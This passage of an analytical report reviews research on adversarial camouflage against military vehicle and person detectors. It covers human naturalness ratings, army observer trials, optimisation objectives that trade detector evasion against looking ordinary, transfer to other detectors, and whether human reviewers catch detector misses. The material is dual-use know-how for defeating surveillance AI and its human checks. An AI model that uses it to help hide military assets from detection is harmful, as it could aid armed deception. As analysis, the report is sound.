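When the RAND team instead scattered the reflectors at random over the scene, the detector's score stayed at 57. The team also searched a few pictures for the best places to put three reflectors, and the best arrangement clustered them around a single vehicle. Reflectors therefore have to sit near a vehicle to work, but there the other side can use their bright spots to find it. Red could put more reflectors on empty ground so that a bright spot no longer meant a vehicle, but the team did not test such a mixture, and it would also alert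 Blue to suspicious activity in the area.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing attacks on radar recognition often need distortions that people can see before they work well. But what a person can see in a radar image depends on training. The RAND report prints radar images of several military vehicles and notes that an analyst can tell them apart but a layperson probably could not, so students would be poor judges of whether such an image looks odd.

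### Asking people whether a picture looks natural

For ordinary photographs, researchers do sometimes ask laypeople whether an attack looks natural, but they often claim that it does without asking. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks. In twenty of these, researchers claimed that their attack looked natural or stealthy. Eleven of the twenty papers included no experiment to support the claim, and in only five had the researchers asked people, each time in a different way.

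One way to test this is to show people an attacked picture beside the clean original. *IAP* (2025), which presents a method for making patches nearly invisible, did this with 28 people who had a background in machine learning. They looked at 20 pairs, half attacked with the new method and half with an older type of patch, MPGD. For each pair, they said whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither had been attacked. They identified the attacked picture in 94.5 percent of the MPGD pairs and 4.2 percent of the pairs that used the new method. Random guessing among the four answers would have given 25 percent, but people who saw nothing wrong could answer "neither."

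People rarely miss a conspicuous patch when they know an attack may be present and can compare the picture with an unaltered one. An analyst usually has neither advantage. The test suits attacks meant to be imperceptible, but a fresh coat of camouflage paint would always fail it because the change is visible. A few participants said that both pictures were attacked, which *IAP* attributes to suspicion that grew over repeated comparisons.

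Li and colleagues asked people to rate how natural a single picture looked, without showing them the original. They used a driving simulator to render a car in seven versions: untouched, with harmless painting, and with each of five published attacks. They showed each version against two backgrounds, in two kinds of light, from 32 angles and at three distances, for a total of 2,688 pictures. The 126 raters, recruited on campus and 22 years old on average, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated it on a five-point scale. At least ten people rated each picture.

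The untouched car scored 3.93 on average, so the simulator's graphics alone had lowered its score by about a point. The best of the five attacks scored 2.77. One of the lower-scoring attacks was the method that *Adversarial Camouflage* had presented as natural-looking. Li and colleagues conclude that all five looked far less natural than a clean picture, at least in a simulated driving scene.

The ratings also depended on the view. The car looked more natural in brighter light, from farther away, from the side and with the camera level, and changing the conditions could raise a score by as much as 35 percent. A drone would see a vehicle from a distance, which helps the attacker, but also from above, which probably does not. The attack that was more natural overall scored lower than *Adversarial Camouflage* at ten metres and from some angles, so the ranking can depend on which viewpoint a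 researcher tests.

People rated a picture as less natural when the eye tracker showed that their gaze was more concentrated, and when it rested more on the car. A strange pattern may attract the eye, or people may look harder at a car that already seems wrong to them; the data fit both explanations. One of the five attacks was supposed to evade human attention, but people's eyes moved over it much as they did over the others.

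Li and colleagues also compared the ratings with PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a standard score based on the average squared change in pixel values. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that PSNR put the pictures in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. The amount of pixel change was therefore a weak guide to what looked natural, as the critics of the norm bound would expect. A model that the team trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of 0.75, but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs, so it cannot yet replace asking people.

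Different attacks are hard to compare, even with human raters. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* notes that methods differ in how much they distort the vehicle and how well they fool the detector, and that these differences can affect judgements of stealth. One of its human studies therefore compared the full method only with versions of it missing one component. Raters found the full method the most natural and stealthy. This result helps engineers decide which components to keep, but it doesn't measure how many people would notice the vehicle.

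### How armies measure noticing

In a military camouflage trial, the observer has to find a target. In the simplest method, one person walks towards a vehicle until they see it, and testers measure the distance. This is realistic but very slow, and the light may change between walks. The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Camouflage Performance Testing Using Observers* (2016) describes faster methods.

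One of them seats up to 24 observers in trailers facing a stretch of country, in separate booths so that nobody can see where the others are looking. Blinds cover the view while the staff move the target. Once the blinds go up, the observers have one or two minutes to search. Anyone who finds the target points a sight at it and presses a button, which records the time and the direction to within a fraction of a degree. In some runs there is no target.

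In photosimulation, observers search indoors, looking at photographs on a monitor. They start with the most distant view and click where they think the target is. The software compares the click with the known position and records a hit or a miss. Observers have only a short time to search, and the limits can be taken from the army's rifle manual, which allows three seconds at 50 metres and one more for every further 50 metres, or eight seconds at 300 metres.

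The usual result is R50, the distance at which half the observers detect the target. In an invented example from the test procedure, 81 percent of observers find an item at 150 metres and 30 percent at 250 metres. A straight line between these points puts R50 at about 211 metres. Another item is found by 87 percent at 250 metres and 46 percent at 350 metres, so its R50 is about 340 metres. Enemy observers could therefore get about 130 metres closer to the first item before half of them noticed it. The US Army's research centre at Natick (NSRDEC) used R50 to compare 18 camouflage patterns in several kinds of terrain, as its *Photosimulation Camouflage Detection Test* (2009) describes.

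Armies also use ratings. In a blending test, observers who know where the target is view it at close range and rate how well it matches its surroundings, from 1 ("stands out") to 100 ("perfect match"). This is close to what Li and colleagues asked their students to do. The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center values the test mainly for its speed. It warns that the results may be more subjective than detection data, that observers may favour a pattern they recognise, and that the military relevance of the scores is hard to explain. It recommends blending tests chiefly for narrowing a long list of patterns to a few for a detection trial.

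Other researchers measure search time. In *Adaptive camouflage of moving targets*, van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet (2020) used recorded imagery to simulate soldiers standing, walking or running, and told participants to respond as soon as they saw one. The researchers note that targets that are well hidden while still are often easy to detect once they move. A pattern's good score on photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it hides a moving lorry from an analyst watching video.

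NATO has issued guidelines for observer trials, but there is no internationally accepted standard for testing camouflage and showing its military effectiveness. Duijnhouwer (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, a project with TNO, writes that developers still either test a few hand-picked patterns on people or rely on software that may not reflect human perception. *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* argues that armies need to reconsider their methods and measures because of AI detection, which the war in Ukraine has made more common.

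The existing trials also use the wrong viewing angle for this purpose. The American procedure acknowledges that cheap drones make the viewing angle important, but does not cover collecting data from elevated positions. *The Theoretical Aspects of Possibilities of an Advanced Videosimulation Test* (2023), in a NATO journal, proposes a trial with drone video, but the drone would imitate a person walking across a field.

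### Does "natural" to a student mean ordinary to an analyst?

None of these studies tested the same adversarial patterns on both laypeople and trained analysts, so nobody has shown that one group's ratings predict what the other will notice, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some evidence favours using students as test subjects. According to NATO guidelines cited in the American procedure, military experience has not proved a consistent major factor in detection range, so civilians may be acceptable substitutes for soldiers in spotting camouflaged targets. But that finding concerns searching a landscape. Analysts interpret pictures taken from above, and their training clearly matters, at least for radar imagery.

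Judging whether a pattern looks ordinary also takes knowledge that searching for a shape does not. Several of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested work the adversarial pattern into a familiar picture. Raters found a cat the most natural of these pictures on a car, but it would look out of place on a tank. A student may accept any green and brown pattern as army paint, while an analyst who follows a particular brigade knows that its lorries are plain green.

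The instructions could also make the ratings exaggerate how often a pattern would give itself away. Students asked to rate naturalness look for something unnatural from the first picture, whereas an analyst is looking for vehicles under time pressure and may never consider the paint. Observers also improve with practice, which is why NATO's guidelines call for practice pictures, and each student rated 320 pictures. When an army first uses a pattern, analysts will never have seen one, but after a few discoveries they will know what to look for, so a trial would have to test analysts with and without that experience.

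Such a trial could borrow most of its design from camouflage tests. Working analysts would search aerial pictures for vehicles without hearing about adversarial patterns beforehand. Some vehicles would carry the computed pattern, some the army's normal camouflage and some plain paint, and some pictures would contain no vehicle. The experimenters would record whether the analyst found the vehicle and, separately, whether the analyst remarked on its appearance. The comparison with normal camouflage is the most important, because analysts may find that odd too. If they called the paint odd on 40 percent of the vehicles with the computed pattern and 35 percent of those in normal camouflage, the computed pattern would stand out only slightly more than the camouflage the army already uses.

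The trial would also need more analysts than such studies usually recruit. If 30 analysts each saw one patterned lorry and none remarked on it, the true rate of remarks could still be nearly 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If an army had a hundred such lorries on view, analysts might then remark on up to ten of them each time they went through pictures of them all.

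## How are adversarial patterns made to look ordinary?

A computer search for an ordinary-looking adversarial pattern tests thousands of candidates, too many for an analyst to check. Researchers therefore use a formula to estimate how ordinary each candidate would look to a person. The published methods differ mainly in what the formula compares the candidates with, which may be army colours, a familiar marking or picture, or the scene around the object.

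### The two-term objective

In the general form of these methods, the computer looks for the pattern T with the lowest total:

total(T) = D(T) + λ · U(T)

D(T) is high when the detector still finds the object, and U(T) is high when the pattern looks unusual by the chosen formula. The designer sets the weight λ. *VFACamou* uses this form directly. Other methods add up more terms, but most of these also help the pattern either evade the detector or look ordinary.

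The computer starts with random colours or an existing pattern on a digital model of the object. It draws the object from many angles and runs the detector on the pictures. Then it adjusts the pattern to lower the total and repeats.

To see what λ does, suppose that the computer had only three patterns to choose from. The scores are invented.

| Pattern | D | U | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 2 |
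|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.90 |
| Muted | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The bright pattern has the lowest total when λ is 0.2, the muted one when λ is 0.6, and the ordinary camouflage when λ is 2. When λ is zero, the total depends only on the pattern's effect on the detector. As λ rises, the computer produces patterns that look more ordinary but attack less effectively, and at very high values the effect on the detector hardly matters. The same λ can produce a strong disguise in one method and almost none in another, because the methods measure U in different units.

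A designer can also replace the penalty with a fixed rule. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, the computer can rearrange the patches of colour but can only use colours from a chosen palette. A penalty would let it use other colours where they weakened the detector enough to outweigh the penalty.

In either case, the computer accounts only for what the formula measures. If U measures only colour, the computer can arrange green and brown into shapes no army would paint, and U will not rise.

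### Army colours and close colour matches

A fixed palette suits military use because armies already paint vehicles and make nets in a few standard colours. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* calls camouflage netting with built-in adversarial patterns an important avenue to explore. Saab sells camouflage, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Saab also warns that a design effective in visible light may still stand out to thermal sensors or radar.

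Another approach is to match the colours already in the picture. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, computed patches for aircraft. They measured the colour difference between each patch and the part of the photograph it covered, using a formula based on how people see colour. They call a patch imperceptible when this difference is smaller than that of an earlier type of patch. Their patch averaged 2,855, the earlier type 4,347 and a plain white patch 5,313. A truly imperceptible patch would score close to zero, so theirs may be inconspicuous at best, and they did not test it with human viewers.

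The closer colours did not weaken the attack. The detector scored 99.99 out of 100 without a patch, 7.27 with the earlier type and 6.71 with the new one. But Wise and Plested used only five photographs and one detector, and they computed a separate patch for each photograph, so each patch had to match only one background. They also placed the patches digitally using the detector's bounding box, which does not ensure that a patch fits within the aircraft's outline. They suggest shaping future patches to the aircraft and printing standard aircraft markings on top, so that the patches look more like they belong there.

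### Markings and familiar pictures

An attacker can also make a pattern resemble something people usually ignore, such as stickers on a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues attacked stop-sign recognition this way in 2018. *Adversarial Camouflage* generalises the idea with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the visual style of another. The attacker chooses a style, such as rust or flaking paint, and the computer works the adversarial changes into it. The attacker can then apply the result to the object or to the background beside it.

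*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) objects that this does not suit soldiers and vehicles, because they move and no single style matches every background. The objection is sound if the pattern has to hide the vehicle from people, but weaker if the pattern only has to look ordinary, since mud on a lorry looks normal in both a forest and a village.

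Other methods start from pictures of familiar things. Hu and colleagues (2021) take an image generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures and search its output for one that fools the detector. Another method starts with a cartoon and limits how far its edges and colours can change. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* why a picture might not arouse suspicion even when it attracts attention. Carmakers wrap test cars in dizzying patterns to hide their shape, and people can tell that the carmaker is hiding something. A car covered in anime characters is just as eye-catching, but people take it for decoration.

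An adversarial pattern disguised as an anime character may look ordinary enough on a civilian car. On a tank, it would look like the crew's decoration rather than an attack on a detector, but it would also make the tank easy to recognise in later pictures.

Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of picture on a vehicle in a simulated city. Averaged over four detectors, the score for finding the vehicle was 0.56 out of 1 when it was bare, 0.43 with the pattern from the image generator, and 0.50 with the cartoon. These attacks are weak, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because Xie and colleagues used ready-made patterns from the earlier work instead of computing new ones for the vehicle.

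### Blending into a simulated landscape

Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, wanted a pattern that people would struggle to pick out from the landscape. Their method first colours a digital figure to match pictures of the landscape as closely as possible. It then changes the colours to defeat a detector, with a penalty for departing from the first result.

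Sun and colleagues tested the patterns on simulated people in three landscapes from a game engine. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of people the detector missed, out of those it found without a pattern. The second is the average squared difference in colour between the person and the landscape, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Pattern | Snowy valley | Forest | Desert |
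|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 858 | 0%, 729 | 0%, 1,377 |
| First stage only (landscape colours) | 27%, 252 | 31%, 169 | 70%, 118 |
| Both stages | 75%, 327 | 76%, 299 | 90%, 525 |
| *Adversarial Camouflage*, adapted by Sun and colleagues | 47%, 736 | 75%, 881 | 47%, 1,225 |

The researchers conclude that the second stage does not spoil the natural look. That is fair for the snowy valley, where the mismatch rose by 30 percent. In the desert it more than quadrupled, although the camouflaged person still matched the sand much better than an uncamouflaged one. No people rated the pictures, and an average over the whole body can obscure a small bright spot that an observer would notice.

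### A learned critic in place of a human viewer

Xie and colleagues also begin with a pattern that matches the scene, but they add a neural network that predicts how natural a picture will look to people. They trained the network on 5,000 pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, had scored for naturalness. To check GPT-4o's scoring, they asked 20 volunteers to rate patterns from seven methods. The correlation between GPT-4o's average score for each method and the volunteers' average was 0.93 when GPT-4o had carefully designed instructions, compared with 0.60 when it had plain ones.

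The computer designs the attack using a general-purpose image model instead of a particular detector. It changes the pattern so that the parts of the picture that most influence this model lie in the background rather than on the vehicle. This is meant to distract other detectors in the same way. The result is kept looking ordinary by the critic, a penalty for departing from the scene-matching pattern, and a penalty for abrupt colour changes.

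The next table averages the four detectors' scores in the simulated city and gives the volunteers' ratings from a second round.

| Pattern on the vehicle | Average detector score | Volunteers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | Not rated |
| Cartoon | 0.50 | 3.65 |
| Image generator (Hu and colleagues) | 0.43 | 3.50 |
| Natural-image pattern (UPC) | 0.40 | 5.83 |
| Two-stage blending (Sun and colleagues) | 0.31 | 6.13 |
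| Four methods that put the attack first | 0.21 to 0.32 | 2.42 to 4.80 |
| Blending with a critic (Xie and colleagues) | 0.19 | 6.02 |

The new method was the strongest attack on average and looked much more natural to the volunteers than the other strong attacks. The older blending method scored slightly higher for naturalness, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few raters.

The ratings have several weaknesses. The scale apparently ran from 0 to 10, since the volunteers' questionnaire resembled GPT-4o's instructions, in which an ordinary bus scored 10. But the volunteers did not rate the bare vehicle, so it is unclear how far a 6 is from normal. The ranking also changed between rounds. In the first, the cartoon and the image-generator pattern both scored about 5.4, higher than two of the attack-first methods, which scored 4.4 and 3.1. In the second, both scored lower than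 the same two methods, although the researchers describe the set-up as unchanged.

GPT-4o rated the disguised vehicle more natural than the bare one, 5.86 to 5.23. When Li and colleagues asked students about five other attacks, the untouched car came first by a wide margin. GPT-4o's scores may reflect how well the vehicle blends into the street, which is not what makes a car look normal. The critic was trained on these scores, and the computer then optimised the pattern to raise the critic's score, so a high GPT-4o score for the finished pattern is weak evidence that people would find it ordinary. A program that predicts where people look also predicted more attention to the disguised vehicle than to the bare one.

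### Camouflage clothing

*VFACamou* applies the two-term objective to clothing. The first term is high when the detector draws a box over the wearer and labels it "person" with high confidence. The second term compares the pattern's colours with common military schemes, such as jungle green and desert yellow, and gives more weight to schemes that suit the place of use. It also penalises patterns that are much flatter or busier than a chosen level, because military patterns usually have moderate contrast at several scales.

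The researchers rendered people wearing the patterns in many poses and counted how often eight detectors missed the person. The pattern computed to fool one detector, Faster R-CNN, caused more misses on all eight than any of four earlier attacks. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer 93 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the best earlier attack, UV-Attack.

They also claim to beat every earlier method when they compute the pattern against another detector, YOLOv8, but in their own results an earlier method, UV-Attack, did better on five of the eight detectors.

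There is little evidence that the patterns look natural. Adding the second term raised a computed measure of colour similarity from 64 to 75 percent, but the researchers report no human ratings. They also do not report how well the attack works without the second term, so any loss of effectiveness from adding it is unknown.

### What the disguise costs

Three other studies did measure the cost. Wise and Plested varied how much the computer worked on matching colours relative to fooling the detector.

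| Emphasis on matching colours | Detector's score (out of 100) | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.9 | 2,635 |
| Medium | 36.4 | 1,809 |
| High | 67.6 | 854 |

A plain white patch brought the detector's score down to 68.6. The best-matched patch therefore did hardly more damage than a blank rectangle.

Sun and colleagues found the same conflict: when they raised the weight on matching the landscape colours, the match improved but the detector missed fewer people. As the weight rose, the improvement in the match levelled off while the attack weakened faster and faster. A designer can therefore make a pattern blend in partly with little loss of attack strength, but making it blend in further weakens the attack much more. At the highest weight they discuss, the detector still missed more than 65 percent of people in the forest and 82 percent in the desert.

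Xie and colleagues tested their pattern with and without the critic and the pull towards the scene. Across three detectors, the average score was 0.59 for the bare vehicle, 0.10 for the pattern without these restraints, and 0.21 for the full method. The restraints therefore reversed about 22 percent of the drop in score that the pattern caused without them.

In the earlier worked example, the loud pattern fooled the detector 80 percent of the time. If a disguise reduced that rate by the same 22 percent, the ordinary-looking pattern would fool the detector about 62 percent of the time and would be the better choice for an attacker once people saw about a third of the scenes. This is only a rough illustration, because a drop in a detector's average score is not the same as a drop in the chance of fooling it.

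Better disguise can accompany a stronger attack. Xie and colleagues improved both by adding the critic to a mild pull towards the scene's colours. YOLOv8's score fell from 0.32 to 0.22, and GPT-4o's naturalness score rose from 4.6 to 5.9. Strengthening the pull worsened both results, raising YOLOv8's score to 0.41 and slightly lowering the naturalness score. Sun and colleagues also got a stronger attack and a closer match by working in two stages than by pursuing both aims at once.

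This is probably because the computer rarely finds the best possible pattern, so a better search can improve both the attack and the disguise. Improving one has to weaken the other only when no such gains are left, and none of these studies shows that its method has reached that point.

### Does the disguise survive a new detector?

An attacker seldom knows which detector the enemy uses, so a pattern has to work on models other than the one it was computed against. Sun and colleagues computed their patterns against YOLOv3. A later model from the same family, YOLOv5, missed 87 to 93 percent of the disguised people, depending on the landscape. Faster R-CNN, which works differently, missed only 23 to 49 percent. In the desert, Faster R-CNN missed 33 percent of people wearing the adapted *Adversarial Camouflage* pattern but 23 percent of those wearing the new one, although Sun and colleagues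 report that their method did best throughout.

Correctly guessing the target detector's family does not guarantee that a pattern will fool it. In *VFACamou*, the pattern computed against YOLOv8 fooled YOLOv9 only 14 percent of the time, while the pattern computed against Faster R-CNN, a detector from a different family, fooled it 56 percent of the time.

Transfer was also poor in a Norwegian study of warships. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, 2020) digitally added greyscale patterns to photographs of frigates so that classifiers would label the frigates as civilian ships. The patterns were not optimised to look ordinary, and two of the three were striped. The researchers compare them with dazzle camouflage, the bold ship painting of the world wars, which made a ship's course and speed hard to judge without hiding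 the ship.

One pattern fooled the classifier it was computed against on five of six photographs. It fooled a larger classifier trained on the same pictures on one of the six, and it had no effect on three classifiers trained on a wider range of ships. The team then computed a pattern against four classifiers at once. Each of the four classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian ships, but the team did not test this pattern on any other classifier.

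Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small tiles and learn how the tiles relate to one another. Older convolutional networks instead build up a picture from local details such as edges. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) used attack techniques developed for convolutional networks to make realistic patches against transformers that classify people. The attacks carried over, but their success depended strongly on the size of the dataset and the method used to pre-train each transformer. The models tested were classifiers, so the result does not show how well such patches would hide a vehicle from a detector.

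### Does it survive a new background?

A pattern that matches one landscape may stand out in another. Sun and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each landscape and did not report how the forest pattern looked in the desert. They also simulated clothing whose landscape colours change with each scene while the adversarial part stays the same. This usually weakened the attack slightly and lowered the mismatch by only about 10 points, when typical values were in the hundreds. Real clothing of this kind would need a material that changes colour on demand.

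Xie and colleagues compute one pattern from many pictures of the same environment, so that it suits several viewpoints. Their simulated scenes are all urban, so they provide little evidence of how well the pattern would work on a vehicle outside a city.

Even deciding what counts as the background can be hard. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* bases a vehicle's new colours on the area around it in a photograph. In a picture taken at a slant, this area may include a hedge beside the vehicle and a roof far behind it. The researchers found that such mixtures made the camouflage less coherent. Their method also edits flat pictures without modelling the vehicle's shape or changes of viewpoint, so a pattern that fits one photograph may not fit the next one from the same drone.

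Army colours avoid part of this problem. A green lorry in a desert is easy to see, but an analyst may conclude that it recently arrived from somewhere else.

### From simulation to printed patterns

Most of these results come from altered photographs or computer simulations.

| Study | Digital test | Printed test | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Løkken and colleagues | Six photographs of frigates | None | None |
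| Wise and Plested | Five photographs of aircraft | None | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated people in three landscapes | None | None |
| Xie and colleagues | Simulated vehicle in a city | Paper on a toy truck | 20 volunteers |
| *VFACamou* | Rendered people in many poses | Clothing on one person, filmed from a drone | None |

The toy truck test is a reason not to rely on simulations. Xie and colleagues printed several patterns on paper, stuck them to the truck and photographed it on asphalt with a phone. YOLOv8 scored 0.74 on the bare truck and 0.84 on the disguised one, so the pattern made the truck easier for that detector to find. Another detector's score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The strongest printed attack came from the method whose pattern GPT-4o rated least natural. Xie and colleagues still rank their own method first because GPT-4o's naturalness rating makes up half of their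 combined score. They refer to further real-world tests in a supplement.

The drone test in *VFACamou* is closer to military use. One person wore a printed shirt and trousers outdoors while a drone filmed from changing distances and angles, and the researchers counted the frames in which five detectors missed the wearer. They report that the pattern remained effective, but they describe no comparison with ordinary clothes, so the detectors may have missed the person in some of those frames even without the pattern. During training, the simulated camera was never more than 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the pattern was not designed for a drone looking steeply down.

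Neither test of printed patterns took place under operational conditions. In its 2023–2027 project *AI – Resistant Camouflage*, the Belgian Royal Military Academy plans to field-test printed patterns in varying light and then to study moving targets and thermal cameras. The academy has not yet announced any field results.

None of the five studies in the table reports a test with trained military observers. Xie and colleagues describe their raters only as volunteers, and the other four studies had no raters.

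## Do human reviewers catch what the detector gets wrong?

Some writers on military AI expect human reviewers to remove most of the danger from adversarial patterns. Danks (2020), in an essay for IEEE Spectrum, notes that people still see a turtle in a picture that a classifier has labelled a rifle, and that tape on a stop sign annoys drivers but doesn't confuse them. He calls human performance "strongly robust" to attacks on AI. He argues that such attacks will not cause instability if armed forces keep people either in the loop, approving each action, or on the loop, supervising and able to step in.

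Alhajjar's essay *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), written for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, gives the same advice as Danks. Much of its argument comes from Danks, so it adds little independent support. Danks wrote that people can "(hopefully!)" recognise an attack, but Alhajjar left out the "hopefully".

The argument works only if the pattern that misleads the detector does not also mislead people. Reviewers must also see the picture, look carefully enough to notice the problem, and trust their own judgement over the detector's. Danks himself doubts that reviewers of intelligence imagery will always see the picture. Some systems process data on the sensor and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. Even if the image still exists, he adds, reviewers may not have time to look at it.

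### Do the patterns mislead people too?

Adversarial changes to an image can also influence people somewhat. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed online participants two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, with 389 participants, they altered one version to make neural networks more likely to classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a truck. Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette.

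When the attack changed each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version it favoured in 52 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes chose that version in 85.3 percent. Larger changes influenced people more, but averaged over limits from 2 to 16 levels, people chose the favoured version only 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

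The experiment forced people to answer an odd question. When they only had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. An analyst checking a field for a lorry is doing something much more like naming, so faint noise will probably not mislead them.

People are somewhat easier to fool when they are rushed or the noise is stronger. Veerabadran and colleagues briefly showed 38 people pictures with changes of up to 32 levels. The noise raised their error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same noise turned upside down, which hardly affects neural networks. About 50 other people sorted similar pictures of cats and dogs with unlimited time, and misclassified 13.5 percent of the attacked pictures and 8.9 percent of those with upside-down noise. The researchers concede that noise this strong may simply have covered details people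 needed.

All these pictures showed everyday things such as animals and bottles. A lorry seen from a high-flying drone may fill only a few dozen pixels, so people have less detail to go on and noise might make it harder for them to recognise. Still, the results mostly support Danks on patterns computed only to fool a machine. They do not cover patterns that are also meant to hide a vehicle from people by blending it into the landscape.

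### Can people tell what the machine sees?

A reviewer who could work out why a detector went wrong might recognise an attack and report it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested something close to this ability with 1,800 people online. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine sometimes labelled pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess its label for each one. One set contained 48 meaningless images that a neural network had labelled as familiar objects. Given a choice between the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's in 74 percent of cases.

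Some of their pictures resembled the physical attacks that an army might use. One experiment used photographs with a small computed patch in a corner, and another used digital models of objects with adversarial surface textures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated from the same data that people agreed with the machine on average 73 percent of the time for the patches and 60 percent for the textured objects, where guessing would have given 50. When people had to choose among 48 labels for the meaningless images, they agreed with the machine only 10 percent of the time.

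Dujmović and colleagues also repeated the test on ten of the meaningless images with harder choices. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", they offered volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can look like that curve. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8 percent with random alternatives to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. People seem to have guessed from colour and shape, and the random alternatives made their guesses look better than they were.

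The researchers had warned these participants that something was wrong and given them a short list of answers, so an analyst would have less to go on. When a pattern hides a lorry, the detector reports nothing, so there is also no label to guess. The findings are more relevant to decoys. If a detector reports a tank where there is a painted board, an analyst may see which shapes misled it but will not necessarily take the board for a tank, since people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one.

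An attentive reviewer also spots an error more easily when the wrong answer is further from what the picture shows. Danks's turtle labelled as a rifle is an easy case. A military lorry labelled as a civilian lorry is harder, because the reviewer expects to see a lorry and does see one. When the detector misses a vehicle, there is no wrong label to notice, and an empty result is plausible for most pictures of fields and roads.

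### People overlook what is rare

Reviewers can miss lorries even if they recognise every one they look at, especially if lorries seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Other researchers have found the same pattern with different people and tasks.

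| Study | Who searched | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Laboratory volunteers | 7% (in half of displays) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff | Ten young adults | 10% (in half of displays) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with a correction key | Ten young adults | 4% (in half of displays) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Evans and colleagues | Breast-screening radiologists | 12% (in half of cases) | 30% (normal clinical work) |
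| Association for Psychological Science | Players of an airport-screening game | 8% (items seen over 1% of the time) | 73% (items seen under 0.15% of the time) |

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argue that many of these misses are slips of the hand. People who almost always press "no target" press it too soon, and some realise a moment later. The researchers gave half their participants a key that reversed the previous answer. Those participants missed 10 percent of rare targets, compared with 31 percent for the others. The researchers doubted that rarity explained radiologists' errors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the participants spent less than three seconds on each display.

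Later evidence from a hospital weakens that reassurance. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the sitting. The images were the same, so the difference came from the conditions of the search, although the radiologists in the sitting also knew they were taking part in a test.

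Training does not remove the effect either. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in screeners who had just completed their training. The largest gap comes from the game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The game's players were not professionals and its rarest items may also have been harder to see, so the 73 percent is not a reliable forecast for analysts.

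For imagery analysts, the detector changes how rare the targets are. Suppose a million pictures arrive and 10,000 contain a vehicle. The detector finds 9,000 of these and wrongly flags 2,000 empty pictures. About 82 percent of the flagged pictures contain a vehicle, so a person who checks them is searching for something common. Among the other 989,000 pictures, only about one in a thousand contains a missed vehicle, and a detector that missed fewer would make them even rarer.

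A spot check of 2 percent of the unflagged pictures would cover 19,780 of them and include about 20 vehicles. At ten seconds a picture, the check would take 55 hours. A reviewer who missed 7 percent of vehicles would find about 19, and one who missed 30 percent would find 14. These estimates are generous because the detector has already found the easy vehicles and left the shaded and distant ones.

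Rarity may also help decoys. When most flagged objects are real, a reviewer gets used to pressing "confirm" and may confirm the occasional inflatable tank. With a detector as unreliable as early versions of Maven, which was wrong more than half the time, a reviewer would routinely reject objects and might reject a real one. These are inferences from studies of people searching for hidden items, which did not test how people review a detector's output.

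### Looking straight at something without seeing it

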